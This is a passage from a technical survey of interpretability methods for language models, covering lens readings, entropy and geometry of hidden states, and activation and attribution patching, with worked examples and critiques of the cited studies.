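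A steep curve is less ambiguous if it plots a share of inputs, since the share can only jump at a layer where many inputs change. In each of his four models, Rana found that the share of questions whose state lay closest to the average state for their own answer jumped at a single layer. Averages of raw margins need more care because a few inputs with margins of 30 can outweigh many with margins near 1. If half the inputs move to +3 and the other half to −3, the average stays at zero even though every input has changed.

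### Early guesses that later layers revise

Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They fed the models passages from English Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and measured a "decision flip rate", the percentage of inputs whose top token at a given layer differs from the model's final prediction. In Pythia-6.9B, later layers replaced the first layer's top token almost 80% of the time when it was one of the ten most common tokens, and nearly every time when it was outside the thousand most common.

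The typical depth varied with the kind of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. In factual answers of several tokens, the later tokens needed fewer layers once the model had written the first. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer such as "New York City" emerged at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12.

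These figures average the onsets of individual inputs, which avoids the problem above, but they can count a default guess as an early success. The lens's early guess is usually a very common word, so if the model's final prediction is "the", an early guess of "the" counts whether or not the early layers have processed the sentence. Gupta and colleagues also measured the layer after which a token never again drops below a given rank, and the results were similar. That measure excludes brief coincidences, but it would still count a default guess that remains top-ranked.

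The multi-token result is harder to explain as a default, since "York" fits few sentences. But the main analysis covers only correct answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the first token of a multi-token answer did not take more layers to emerge than a single-token answer, though later tokens still tended to emerge sooner than the first. The late start of multi-token answers may therefore not extend beyond correct recall.

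A default answer can also distort onsets in tasks with fixed options. In a test on film reviews, Pythia-6.9B moved "positive" and "negative" to the top of its ranking in the first half of the network, and on average it favoured "positive" until the last layer. Its "positive" answers will then appear to settle early and its "negative" answers late, even if the model evaluates both kinds of review at the same depth. Reporting onsets separately for each answer would reveal this distortion.

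### How many candidates remain

The margin follows the leading answer and one rival. To follow the whole field, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, computed the entropy of the logit lens's distribution at each layer:

$$H_\ell = -\sum_v p_\ell(v)\,\log p_\ell(v).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is log 2, or 0.69, when two tokens share it equally, and 1.39 when four do. A rise from one layer to the next suggests that the model is adding candidate tokens, and a fall suggests that it is discarding some. Ali and colleagues checked this interpretation by counting the tokens in the smallest set that held 60% of the probability. In four models, changes in entropy and changes in that count had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88.

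The researchers then compared entropy curves from 12 models in the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 100 million and 9 billion parameters. The curves grouped by family more than by size. GPT models began with many candidates and steadily reduced them, while Llama models began with few, had many through most of the network and reduced them at the end. When the researchers plotted depth as a fraction of the whole network, the curves for small and large models from the same family lined up.

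Some of this may reflect how well the logit lens fits each family. Low entropy in Llama's first layers, for instance, need not mean that the model's prediction was concentrated on a few words. Repeating the comparison with a tuned lens would help show how much of the difference comes from the lens.

The curves also differed by task. Ali and colleagues gave six models 2,400 prompts based on short stories and asked them to continue the story, count its words or name its subject. A simple classifier that matched each curve to its nearest neighbours scored between 94.8 and 98.4 at telling the three tasks apart, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score stayed high on a set of prompts that included stories with their words in random order, so the difference is unlikely to come from the stories' wording alone.

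The researchers tested whether the widening and narrowing matter by skipping layers while the models answered multiple-choice exam questions. For each question, they skipped the layers with the largest rises in entropy, those with the largest falls, or layers chosen at random. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. Skipping widening layers also reduced accuracy more than skipping narrowing layers in three of the four Gemma models, but reduced it less in the instruction-tuned Gemma2-2B.

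This test goes further than observing a trend because it changes the computation. But skipping a layer removes everything the layer does, and the layer's effect on the number of candidates may be incidental. Random layers are also an imperfect comparison if the number of candidates tends to rise most at depths where skipping any layer would be harmful. The test shows that these layers are important, but not that they are important because they increase the number of candidates.

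### The shape of a cloud of states

Another approach measures how the states for a whole dataset are arranged, without reference to the vocabulary. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of these states at every layer of 28 open models as they answered multiple-choice questions. Intrinsic dimension is how many numbers are needed to specify any point in a set. It is two for a crumpled sheet of paper, even though the sheet occupies three-dimensional space.

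One of their estimators needs only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If $\mu$ is the second distance divided by the first, then in a $d$-dimensional cloud of locally even density

$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d} \quad \text{for } x \ge 1.$$

The median ratio is therefore $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 for points on a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions. The more nearly equal the two neighbours' distances are, the higher the dimension.

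The estimates mostly fell between 5 and 37, although the vectors have between 768 and 4,096 entries. For the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, the estimated dimension typically rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Joshi and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure how often the top token at each layer was the correct option. This accuracy tended to jump shortly after the dimension peaked. They interpret this as the model first spreading information out and then compressing it into the few distinctions the answer requires.

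The pattern had exceptions. When Pythia models did arithmetic, accuracy in the larger ones began to rise after a low point in the dimension of the residual stream, whereas in the multiple-choice tests the rise followed a peak in the dimension of the feed-forward outputs. The dimension at the last layer correlated only weakly with a model's accuracy, and the correlation disappeared when the researchers kept only the models that beat the baseline.

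The order of events is also only modest evidence that the peak and the jump are connected, because a peak in the middle of a network will come before almost anything that happens late in it. Joshi and colleagues call the relationship correlational. The method cannot give an onset for an individual question, because only a cloud of states has an intrinsic dimension. If half the questions settled at layer 12 and half at layer 20, the estimate at layer 16 would describe a mixture of the two groups.

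### Updates that have a direction

Entropy and intrinsic dimension both reduce a layer to one number, which can hide opposite effects. Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" start with equal logits. One layer raises the logit for "safe" by 2 and lowers the logit for "unsafe" by 2, while another does the reverse. Entropy falls by the same amount in both cases.

Jung and Jung (2026), in *Tracing Logit Trajectories Across Layer Depth*, avoid this by treating the change in logits between adjacent layers as a vector, with one entry for each token:

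$$u_{i,\ell} = z_{i,\ell} - z_{i,\ell-1}.$$

They combine these vectors into a pattern for the whole dataset and describe it with signals such as coherence and angular rotation. Coherence measures how far a set of vectors point the same way, and rotation measures how much the direction turns. One standard way to compute coherence across inputs divides the length of the summed vector by the sum of the individual lengths:

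$$R_\ell = \frac{\big\lVert\sum_i u_{i,\ell}\big\rVert}{\sum_i \lVert u_{i,\ell}\rVert}.$$

Coherence equals 1 when every input moves in the same direction and 0 when the movements cancel. Unlike an average curve, it distinguishes a small average update caused by inputs moving in different directions (low coherence) from one where little is happening (high coherence).

Jung and Jung found consistent patterns across model layers in six languages and five language tasks, though measures based on divergence or similarity often obscured them. They chose safety classification as their case study because no single rule defines what is safe. They examined how clearly the trajectories separate on a plot and how well those trajectories support classification. Any separation could instead reflect vocabulary, since harmful requests tend to use different words from harmless ones. Testing harmful and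 harmless requests that share most of their words would show whether the trajectory adds information beyond vocabulary.

Direction also explains how two states can look alike and still lead to different answers. Suppose a toy model's unembedding has the row (0, 5) for "river" and (0, −5) for "money". The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) are only about 0.02 apart in cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite ones. But the margin of "river" over "money" is +10 in the first state and −10 in the second, because the unembedding multiplies the large first coordinate, which the states share, by zero.

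Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, looked for this effect in GPT-2-Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They used about 250 pairs of sentences per model, with each pair using a word such as "bank" or "mouse" in two different senses. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two states and the KL divergence between the logit lens's predictions from them. For words with unrelated meanings in GPT-2-Small, the average distance rose from 0.069 in the early layers to 0.215 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.167 in the late layers. The average divergence rose throughout, from 2.08 to 10.70 to 16.45. In the other two models, distance also peaked in the middle layers and divergence was greatest in the late layers, although the distance in Qwen2.5-32B rose again at the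 final layer.

When the researchers swapped late states between the two sentences, about 95% of the top ten predicted tokens matched those of the sentence the state came from. Although the late states had moved closer together, they still held the information that made the predictions differ. Checking whether a model's late states resemble known examples could therefore miss a difference that decides the output.

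The rising divergence is weaker evidence, partly because Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose next-token predictions differed by a set amount, which guaranteed some late divergence. It is also unclear how much of the difference reflects meaning. One of their examples pairs "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In both sentences, the clue to the meaning of "bank" comes after the word. A state does not depend on later text, so the two states for "bank" can differ only because of the words before it. A control with reordered sentences produced smaller distances than the ambiguous words did, but it does not remove this problem.

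### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

An average over a dataset may combine groups of inputs that behave differently, and a good study predicts those groups in advance. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) did this in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* with questions such as what the capital of Illinois is, where Chicago is better known than the correct answer, Springfield. They used the logit lens to track the margin between the correct and incorrect answers in 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters.

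Two statistics summarised each question. "Time to decision" is the first layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, or the last layer if it never does. (The printed formula takes the largest such layer instead of the smallest, which would return the final layer every time.) The other, "change of mind", starts from the lowest margin at any layer, $m_{\min}$. If that is zero or above, the score is zero. Otherwise it is

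$$\mathrm{CoM} = \min\{0,\, m_L\} - m_{\min},$$

where $m_L$ is the final margin. A model that favours Chicago by 3 in the middle layers and ends up favouring Springfield scores 3. The name is slightly misleading, because a model that favours Chicago by 3 and ends up favouring it by 1 scores 2 without having changed its answer.

Both scores were generally higher for the 42 capitals with a tempting rival than for the 20 without one, and higher for untypical animals, such as whales, than for typical ones. The change-of-mind score did not follow this pattern for logical arguments or for sentences that tested gender stereotypes. Results also varied with model size. On the capitals with a rival, GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 favoured the correct one throughout. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the tempting city in its middle layers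 before switching to the correct one.

Hu and colleagues then asked whether the same questions were hard for people. They had 56 people type the capitals while software recorded each keystroke, and 41 others choose between two cities. For the animals, they used existing recordings of how 108 people moved a mouse towards the right category. They first used a regression to predict people's accuracy and signs of effort from the models' final-layer scores alone, then added one trajectory statistic at a time. This improved the prediction in many combinations of model and task, though not all, so the trajectory holds information about difficulty that the final scores lack.

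Models and people may still work through the question in different ways. For example, a city's fame could slow both down through different mechanisms. Larger models were not consistently better at predicting human behaviour, and on the animal task they were worse.

### Correct answers that later layers override

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) described cases like question C in the table, where the correct answer leads and then loses. When a prompt contained examples with wrong labels, answers read from intermediate layers could be more accurate than the model's final answers, because later layers overrode correct answers.

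In *TRACE*, Ranade (2026) tried to use such trajectories to correct a model's answers. In one example, Qwen3-14B favours the truthful answer to a trivia question from layer 0 to layer 39, then switches to "21 years old" in the final layer. The trajectory shows where the truthful answer lost its lead, but not why. The final layer may have added a popular misconception, or the earlier lead may have existed only in the lens's reading of those layers.

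The method scores each candidate answer at every layer by its average log-probability per token. It then calculates how many independent directions the candidates' relative scores vary in across the second half of the network, using

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where each $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation along one direction. The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 2 if it divides equally between two. With only two candidates, it is always 1.

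If the scores vary in more than one direction and the final layer is uncertain, the method can use the ranking from the layer that separates the candidates most clearly. In the trivia example, it chose layer 31 and restored the truthful answer. If the scores vary in only one direction, the correction depends on a ratio computed from the model's weights. For nine of the 15 models tested, the method adjusts the final scores using a summary of several layers. For the other six, it uses the layer 0 scores instead whenever the final layer gives every candidate a low score.

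Ranade tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on two parts of HaluEval, which contains true and invented answers and summaries. The share of items on which the truthful candidate scored highest rose in all 45 combinations of model and test, by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Gemma-3-1B gained the most, rising from 30.2% to 77.4% on HaluEval's summaries.

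HaluEval pairs a correct version of each item with an invented one, so that starting point is well below the 50% expected by chance. Always picking the version the model ranked lower would have scored 69.8%. Most of the gain could therefore come from reversing a consistent bias, perhaps towards a certain length or style, without recovering any fact the model had computed and then lost.

The fallback to layer 0 raises a similar doubt. Layer 0 is the state before any layer has run, so it contains only the token just before the one being scored. The question therefore cannot affect the score of any token after the first in each candidate. When the choice is between two candidates, this fallback is the only correction available to those six models, and it raised their HaluEval scores by 2 to 30 points. Those gains must come almost entirely from the wording of the candidates. Repeating the test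 on the other nine models with the questions removed would show how much of their improvement also comes from the wording.

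## Testing causes by replacing internal states

Lens readings and dataset statistics don't show whether a model uses the information researchers find in its states. Activation patching tests this by copying a state from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and checking whether the answer changes.

### Three runs and a score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method using two prompts that differ only in the landmark they name.

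1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its internal states. The answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the scores. The answer is "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the state at one layer and position with the stored one. The remaining layers then compute from the new state as usual.

Repeating the third step at every layer and position shows where the difference between the two landmarks affects the answer. The prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

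The usual score is the share of the original margin that the patch restores:

$$E = \frac{m_{\mathrm{patched}} - m_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{m_{\mathrm{clean}} - m_{\mathrm{corrupted}}},$$

where $m$ is the margin of "Paris" over "Rome". Suppose the margin is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The effect is then (1.5 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.7. The patch recovered 3.5 of the 5 units that separate the two runs, and the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

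An effect of 0 means the patch left the margin unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the margin. The effect is negative if the patch pushes the margin the wrong way, and above 1 if it overshoots. The effects of different states need not add up to 1. A late state already contains the results of earlier ones, so two states on the same route can each score close to 1.

In this example, the answer changes once the effect passes 0.4, where the margin reaches zero. A researcher who recorded only the answer would therefore count an effect of 0.39 as nothing and one of 0.41 as a complete success. Recording probabilities causes a similar problem. With two possible answers, raising the margin from −1 to 1 raises the probability of "Paris" from 27% to 73%, but raising it from −6 to −4 adds less than two percentage points. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024)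 therefore recommends the margin, which it calls the logit difference. It also warns that a patch can raise the margin by damaging the model, if the damage lowers the logit for "Rome". Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The procedure above tests whether restoring a state is sufficient to bring back the answer in a corrupted run. Researchers can also do the reverse, inserting a corrupted state into a clean run to test whether the model needs the original state to keep its answer.

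Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed into a third.

| What the third component requires | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Break A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either A or B | Answer restored | No effect |

Suppose a model's answer depends on two components, A and B. If the model needs both, restoring only A won't recover the answer because B is still corrupted. Breaking only A won't change the answer if either component is enough, because B still supplies it. In real models, some attention heads take over in this way when others are disturbed. A component that seems unimportant in one test can therefore be important in the other.

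A restoring test can also miss everything upstream of the state it restores. In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output brings the answer back, because the stored value already reflects what the head did in the clean run. Restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing, so someone who used only the restoring test would overlook the head.

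Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found such a disagreement in real models. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt and then restored the outputs of single modules at the subject's last token. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention modules recovered much of the correct answer's probability. They then returned selected modules in a restored run to their corrupted values. Corrupting the attention layers with the most concentrated effects reduced the restoration by only 8%, compared with 84% for the feed-forward blocks. In a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the reduction for attention was about zero.

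Choe and colleagues attribute the difference to attention's ability to carry information along other paths. In a follow-up, they set the outputs of five consecutive attention layers to zero, and far fewer plausible answers appeared among the model's top 50 tokens. The result fits their explanation, but the follow-up also used zeros instead of corrupted values and measured a different outcome, so it does not isolate the effect of blocking other paths.

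### The prompt pair sets the question

A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. If the starting prompt is "The Colosseum is in", pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates information about the landmark, and pairing it with an Italian version locates information about the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates the part of the model that determines which fact to retrieve. None of these pairs would reveal a component that behaves the same way on both prompts, such as one that detects that the next word should be a place.

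Even within one task, patching results can depend on which word is changed. Zhang and Nanda used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching found at most one of the three. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the method found all three.

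Results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Causal tracing, for example, uses random noise instead of a different name. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of the middle feed-forward blocks was two to five times as high with noise as with a different name. They recommend changing the name where possible, because noise can put a model into states unlike any that occurred in training.

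### Choosing what to replace

Replacing a whole state tests everything the model has written at one position up to that layer. This is a good way to follow information through the text. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* did this in GPT-2 small with another sentence in which John gives Mary something, this time a bag. The corrupted prompt had "Mary" in place of the second "John". In early layers, only the state at that second name could restore the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position. The test shows where the model keeps the information about who gave the bag, but not how the model uses it. The model might already have worked out the answer when the information moved, or it might have moved the giver's name and ruled it out afterwards.

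More specific patches replace the output of one component. An attention module contains several heads, and each applies its own weights to earlier positions. Replacing one head's output tests the effect of the information that head brings in. Replacing a feed-forward block's output tests the effect of what the block adds at its own position, including any fact it retrieves there. If replacing the whole state at some layer has a large effect but replacing any one component's output in that layer does not, earlier layers probably supplied the information.

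Path patching is narrower still, because it changes only what one component receives from another. Suppose replacing component A's output changes the answer, and so does replacing the output of a later component, B. A may affect the answer only through B, or it may affect the answer directly while B strengthens or weakens the result. Replacing whole outputs can't distinguish these cases because the answer changes in both. Path patching can test for a direct effect by replacing only A's direct contribution to the model's output, which changes the answer only if a direct route exists.

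### Estimating many patches from one gradient

Each patch needs its own run of the model, so testing every component separately is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together with two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as each internal number changes. If $a$ is the output of a component, the estimated change in the margin is

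$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\mathrm{clean}} - a_{\mathrm{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose a component's output is (1, 0) in the corrupted run and (3, −1) in the clean run, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2). The difference is (2, −1), so the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. Dividing by the 5-unit gap between the two runs in the earlier example gives a scaled effect of 0.16.

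The formula assumes that the rate of change is constant between the corrupted value and the clean one. Nanda found this assumption reasonable for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but poor for whole residual-stream states, where a patch changes much more.

*AtP** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One occurs when a head already gives almost all of its attention to one position. Suppose a head chooses between two positions whose scores differ by 6. Softmax gives the leading position a weight of 0.998, and the gradient there is close to zero. If a patch changes the difference to −6, the true weight falls to 0.002, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.03. *AtP** corrects this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

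The other problem arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If it raises the margin by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by a tenth makes it −0.99, so the estimated total is 0.01. To catch such cases, they repeat the calculation, each time removing the gradient through one layer. They recommend using the estimates to choose components and then testing the leading ones with real patches.

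Other researchers have extended or corrected the method. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, applies it to connections between components. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from another way of tracing an output back through the network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to account for some of the curvature that a straight-line estimate ignores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) runs a few real patches, measures the errors in the corresponding estimates, and uses those errors to adjust the remaining estimates.

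### How a retrieved fact reaches the last position

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) developed an influential early account of factual recall by blocking information instead of replacing it. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". The model had answered all of its prompts correctly. At various depths, they stopped the last position from attending to selected earlier words and measured the probability of the answer.

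Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does. Geva and colleagues blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information could otherwise pass through a neighbouring layer. The results therefore identify a range of layers rather than a single one.

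At the subject's last token, words related to the subject made up a growing share of the logit lens's top 50 tokens, reaching nearly half in later layers. Cancelling ten early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention modules reduced it by less than 30%. So the early feed-forward blocks seem to collect many facts about the subject before the model selects the relevant one.

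Most of the selection of the answer happens in the attention modules. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention module's update to the last position had the model's answer as its top token. The figure fell to 30.2% when the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention was not just copying the top token from there.

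The account may not hold for every model family. Choe and colleagues found support for it in most GPT models, but their results suggest that early attention in Qwen models also contributes to what is stored at the subject.

### When the answer letter arrives

Multiple-choice questions make decisions easier to study because the possible answers are fixed, but they add a step, since the model must choose an option and then produce its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied this step in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. It used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 1,000 from HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. A third task used questions written for the study that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" A model that fails this task probably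 has trouble with the multiple-choice format rather than the facts.

The main patching test used two versions of each question, one with the correct option at A and the other with it at B. It included only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions. One layer at a time, the test replaced the state at the last position in the A version with the state from the B version and measured the scores of all four letters.

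In Olmo, patches before layer 24 (of 32) did not change the predicted letter on the copying task. Patching layer 24 switched the prediction to B, and later layers did not reverse the change. Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, a harder task, with small effects at layers 22 and 23. Patching components separately showed that the effect at layer 24 came from attention, specifically from one of the layer's 32 heads.

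In the same model, the logit lens showed the largest increases in the correct letter's score at layers 26 and 29. Layer 24 had determined the answer before the lens showed it clearly, so using the lens to find the onset layer would have placed it too late. The lens also showed that feed-forward blocks raised the scores of all the letters together, while attention favoured the correct one.

When Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the correct option in the same place but changed the labels from letters to the numbers 1 to 4, the decisive layer in Olmo changed to 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option and layer 29 the label at that position. Results with unusual labels support this. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the logit lens first showed some preference for A, B, C or D, then a shift to the right labels at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen.

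These tests changed only the last position in the prompt. A switch at layer 24 shows that information about the answer has reached that position by that layer, but the model could have chosen the option earlier, while reading the list.

Results from a few models may also fail to generalise. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two techniques on up to 36 models. Both techniques patch in vectors to make a model perform a task without examples, and they worked well in some models and poorly in others. The paper's logit-lens results were more consistent with those of Wiegreffe and colleagues. On TruthfulQA, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer.

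### Choosing an option before its letter

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for the choice at earlier positions. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers) on 2,365 school science questions with four options, and on 100 simple questions about colours in which the prompt stated the answer.

They first trained probes on the line break after each option to predict whether that option was correct. Probes trained on the science questions separated right from wrong colours perfectly without further training, from layer 12 onwards in Llama and layer 20 onwards in Qwen. They then trained a second set of probes to identify the winning option from states after the end of the list. The winner was readable in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in later layers at the words that introduce the answer,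 "Answer: (".

A probe that has learned "the winner is A" could have detected either the letter A or the first position in the list. To tell which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, kept the options in order, and retested the same probes. At the end of the list, the probes still identified the winner's position but not its letter, while near the answer they identified the letter but not the position. This suggests that the model first selects an option by its content and later attaches the letter.

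Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the state that the winner probes read, one position at a time. This had almost no effect on the answer at the end of the list, even though the probes could read the winner there, or at the word "Answer". The effect rose sharply at the opening bracket, just before the model writes the letter, and in places exceeded 1.

They had more success with the line breaks after individual options. Suppose the clean prompt lists white at A and black at C, white is correct, and the corrupted prompt swaps the two colours. The patch can match options by content, which moves the clean value for white to its new position, C. It can also match them by letter, which inserts the clean value for white at A, where black is now. A second version of the test keeps the colours in place and swaps the letters. The table shows the effects of replacing either the single direction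 that the correctness probe reads or the whole state.

| What changed, and how the patch matched options | Llama, one direction | Llama, whole state | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters moved, matched by content | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters moved, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Contents moved, matched by content | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
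| Contents moved, matched by letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Wong and colleagues conclude from the one-direction results that this signal is tied more closely to an option's letter than to its content, but the low scores when they matched by content have a simpler explanation. White is correct in both prompts, so its correctness value is probably about the same in both, and replacing one with the other changes little. Matching by letter gives a wrong option the value of a correct one, which moved the answer towards that option in both models. This is good evidence that the models use their evaluations of individual options, whether or not those evaluations are tied to letters.

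The whole-state results also suggest that the state after each option already carries that option's letter, even though the winning letter is not yet readable at the end of the list. In Llama, when only the letters had moved, inserting the clean state after the same option fully restored the old letter. However, these scores use the logit of a single letter instead of a margin, so a patch that raised the logits of all four letters would also appear to work.

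The evidence that the model chooses the content first and the letter second thus comes mainly from the probes. The patches show that the evaluations after each option affect the choice and that the state just before the answer controls the letter, but they do not show that the model uses the winner it appears to have stored at the end of the list. It may instead return to the individual options when it reaches the answer, or it may use the stored winner in a form the probe did not capture. Replacing the whole state at the end of the list, with and without the states after each option, would help distinguish these possibilities.

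## How far the causal tests can be trusted

Using the result of activation patching to explain how a model normally works requires assuming that the changed state resembles one the model could reach by itself, that later layers respond to it in their usual way, and that the effect holds for other inputs. Researchers have found that each of these assumptions fails in some cases.

### States outside the model's normal range

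A patched state combines parts of two runs, and no real input may ever produce that combination. Grant, Han and colleagues illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). Suppose the states for one class of input fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that avoids this problem is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

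The researchers then checked three common methods in language models. Mean-difference patching adds to a state the difference between the average states of two groups of inputs. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a state as a combination of a few recurring features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in the state that, when swapped between two prompts, produce the answers a proposed explanation predicts. All three produced states that differed from natural ones by more than their baseline for natural variation.

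Leaving the normal range can be harmless. If $W$ is the next weight matrix and $v$ is a direction it ignores, so that $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh,$$

and adding $v$ to the state changes nothing downstream. The harmful cases are those in which the unusual state activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive.

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this happens. It reads a state of four numbers $(a, b, c, d)$ and has three units:

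$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \max(0,\ b - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \max(0,\ a + b - c - d).$$

The score is the sum of the three, and a positive score means class A. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Mean-difference patching adds this vector to each B state to turn it into an A.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
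| First A state, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B state, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the class to A. The first works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. The second works through unit 1, as a genuine A state can. Someone who checked only the class would count both as evidence for the same mechanism.

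One remedy is to move the patched state to the nearest point among mixtures of natural A states. When Grant and colleagues do this, the change of class disappears, and they conclude that the unnatural state had caused it. This conclusion is doubtful given their own numbers. The correction moves both patched states to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is halfway between the two natural A states and gets a score of zero from the network. The correction has therefore produced another unnatural state. It has also removed the effect through unit 1 along with the effect through unit 3.

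Another remedy is to train DAS with a penalty for patched states that stray from natural states with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the distance without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, alignments that stayed closer to natural states worked better on classes outside their training data. But Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance only lowers the risk, since even a small shift can activate a hidden unit.

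A patch may also appear harmless because the researchers tested it in too few contexts. In an extension of the small network, a patched state gives class A until a separate context variable passes 0.75, then gives a third class. In a natural run, the variable could not cause that switch while it was below 1. Testing the same patch in several contexts would help, though no test can cover them all.

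### The dispute over dormant pathways

Unnatural states are a particular concern when a patch replaces only one direction within a state. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patch from prompt A into prompt B is

$$h_B^{\mathrm{patched}} = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v,$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far each prompt's state extends along $v$. The patch changes the answer only if $v$ differs between the prompts and also affects the output.

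Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, pointed out that $v$ can get these two properties from unrelated directions. One direction may differ between the prompts but have no effect on later layers. Another may be able to change the answer but normally be dormant, with the same value on both prompts. Patching along a direction halfway between them uses the difference in the first to change the value of the second.

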